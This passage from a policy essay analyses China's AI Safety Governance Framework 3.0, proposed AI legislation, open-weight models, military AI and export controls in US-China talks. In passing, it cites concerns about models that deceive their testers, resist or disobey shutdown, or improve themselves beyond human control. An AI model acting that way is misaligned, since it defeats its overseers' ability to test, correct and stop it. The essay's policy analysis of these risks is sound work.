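The most important recent example is Framework 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee published the first two versions, in 2024 and 2025, to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative contains the slogan, so there is a documented link from the doctrine to domestic guidance, although the slogan does not appear in the preface or principles of Framework 3.0.

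Attention to loss of control has grown with each version. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models. Version 3.0 includes preventing loss of control in one of its five governing principles. According to its preface, AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, as models learn to optimise and recursively improve themselves. The preface calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control. Version 3.0 also adds separate categories for the risks of AI agents and of robots. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world.

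So Framework 3.0 is much more explicit about loss of control than the doctrine's texts are. But it is guidance, and falling short of it is not in itself illegal. Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company, and suggested that firms which follow it will earn more trust from users. In China, guidance that regulators use this way can matter a good deal. The drafters also call promoting innovation the "first priority", in the same paragraph as their request to study catastrophic risks.

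That order matters because Chinese companies are pursuing what the preface warns about. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The framework tells regulators to be watchful about this, but it is guidance and cannot make Zhipu stop.

A law could fill the gap on loss of control. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Those standards would have to cover training, when a model might first learn to deceive its testers. But this is still only a plan to legislate, and to fill the gap the law would have to cover loss of control explicitly and set out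 what a company must do when a model resists shutdown or starts to improve itself faster than its makers can test it. Miailhe thought China was well placed to act because it has already shown that it can govern through compulsory rules, which he expects advanced AI agents to need more and more.

Enforcement would be a large job in any case. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Most are far from the frontier, so a law on loss of control would work better if it focused on the few companies training the most capable ones.

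### Openly released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Here the frame makes agreement harder, because China's promise to share AI with the Global South depends partly on companies that publish their weights.

China's own regulators recognise the risks of open models. TC260's drafters write that others can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that no developer can push a repair to every copy. They also criticise closed models, because outsiders cannot easily audit rules that a single company designs in private. Chinese developers similarly argue for openness because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify open models and use them for defence, as The Straits Times reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

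Both points are sound for most models. The exception is a model whose misuse could cause a catastrophe, because letting defenders inspect it does not stop attackers from stripping out its safeguards. Qing Yuan does not address this exception, but blames criminals who use open-source tools and, a few paragraphs later, laments that cooperation on open-source sharing has stalled.

China could keep most of its promise by running its most dangerous models on its own servers and giving developing countries remote access. Users would then depend on Beijing's goodwill, much as users of American models depend on Washington's. China's open models are supposed to spare them that dependence, so Chinese diplomats would find it hard to persuade those countries to accept the change.

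### Weapons and chips

The frame offers a principle for military AI, that humans should keep control of weapons. The Foreign Ministry linked this principle to the doctrine in 2021, and Xi and Biden agreed in Lima to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Qing Yuan usefully points out that international law has not settled who is guilty when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. The proposed remedy is long-term dialogue, but WAICO cannot host it because its agreement covers only civilian AI.

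The two governments may have gone further than the essay. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" on AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs. If so, the agreement goes beyond both the Lima understanding and China's readout of the meeting, which mentions neither point. The commitment is also loose, because a human who takes two seconds to approve whatever target a machine proposes is still involved in the decision. Only the Americans announced the agreement, so it is not yet clear whether Chinese officials understood it the same way.

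The Chinese texts undermine a deal most directly when they discuss export controls. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of treating AI as a security weapon, imposing repeated unilateral controls and forming exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan argues that these practices contribute to falling trust, and that falling trust is why work on military AI and joint risk assessment cannot advance. A reader could easily conclude that Washington must lift the controls before serious cooperation on AI's dangers can begin.

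TC260 goes further and lists export controls as a safety risk in their own right. It puts "unilateral coercive measures" that cut off chips and software under the inherent risks of AI, the same broad heading as models that disobey shutdown orders. This has some logic, because a hospital that loses its software supplier is less safe. But a joint working group that used this list to set its agenda would have to discuss American chip policy as a hazard. Xi's remark on AI in the Shenzhen readout leaves out this complaint, so the texts make a bargain harder without ruling one out.

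### Leaving the terms to negotiators

A defender of the frame could object that this list asks too much of it. On this view, a doctrine is meant to make talks politically acceptable at home, and people who know about computing clusters and test results should write the terms. The defender could add that vagueness is useful, because naming thresholds in advance would give both governments something to reject before they met.

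This reply works well for alerts, which the frame simply doesn't cover and engineers could work out. It is weaker on who slows down. The 1992 climate treaty postponed a similar question. Governments accepted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" and left binding numbers for later. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set targets for rich countries and none for China, and the United States never ratified it. The broad principle had brought everyone into the same treaty but left them free to disagree about what it required.

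The reply also depends on negotiators having instructions. Xiao Qian wrote in August that Beijing had not announced a clear agenda for the talks, and Qing Yuan's essay did not provide one. Chinese officials may have privately given their delegation detailed instructions, which would be normal practice and would weaken this objection considerably.

The frame does not help where Chinese doctrine works against cooperation. A Chinese negotiator who offered inspections, or a limit on releasing dangerous weights, would have to defend the offer at home against colleagues who cite the same official texts on sovereignty and open access. The negotiator can now reply with Qing Yuan's red lines and the warning about human survival from *Qiushi*, which few officials would want to contradict, and TC260 has described the behaviour to watch for. The leadership would still have to decide what China was prepared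 to stop.
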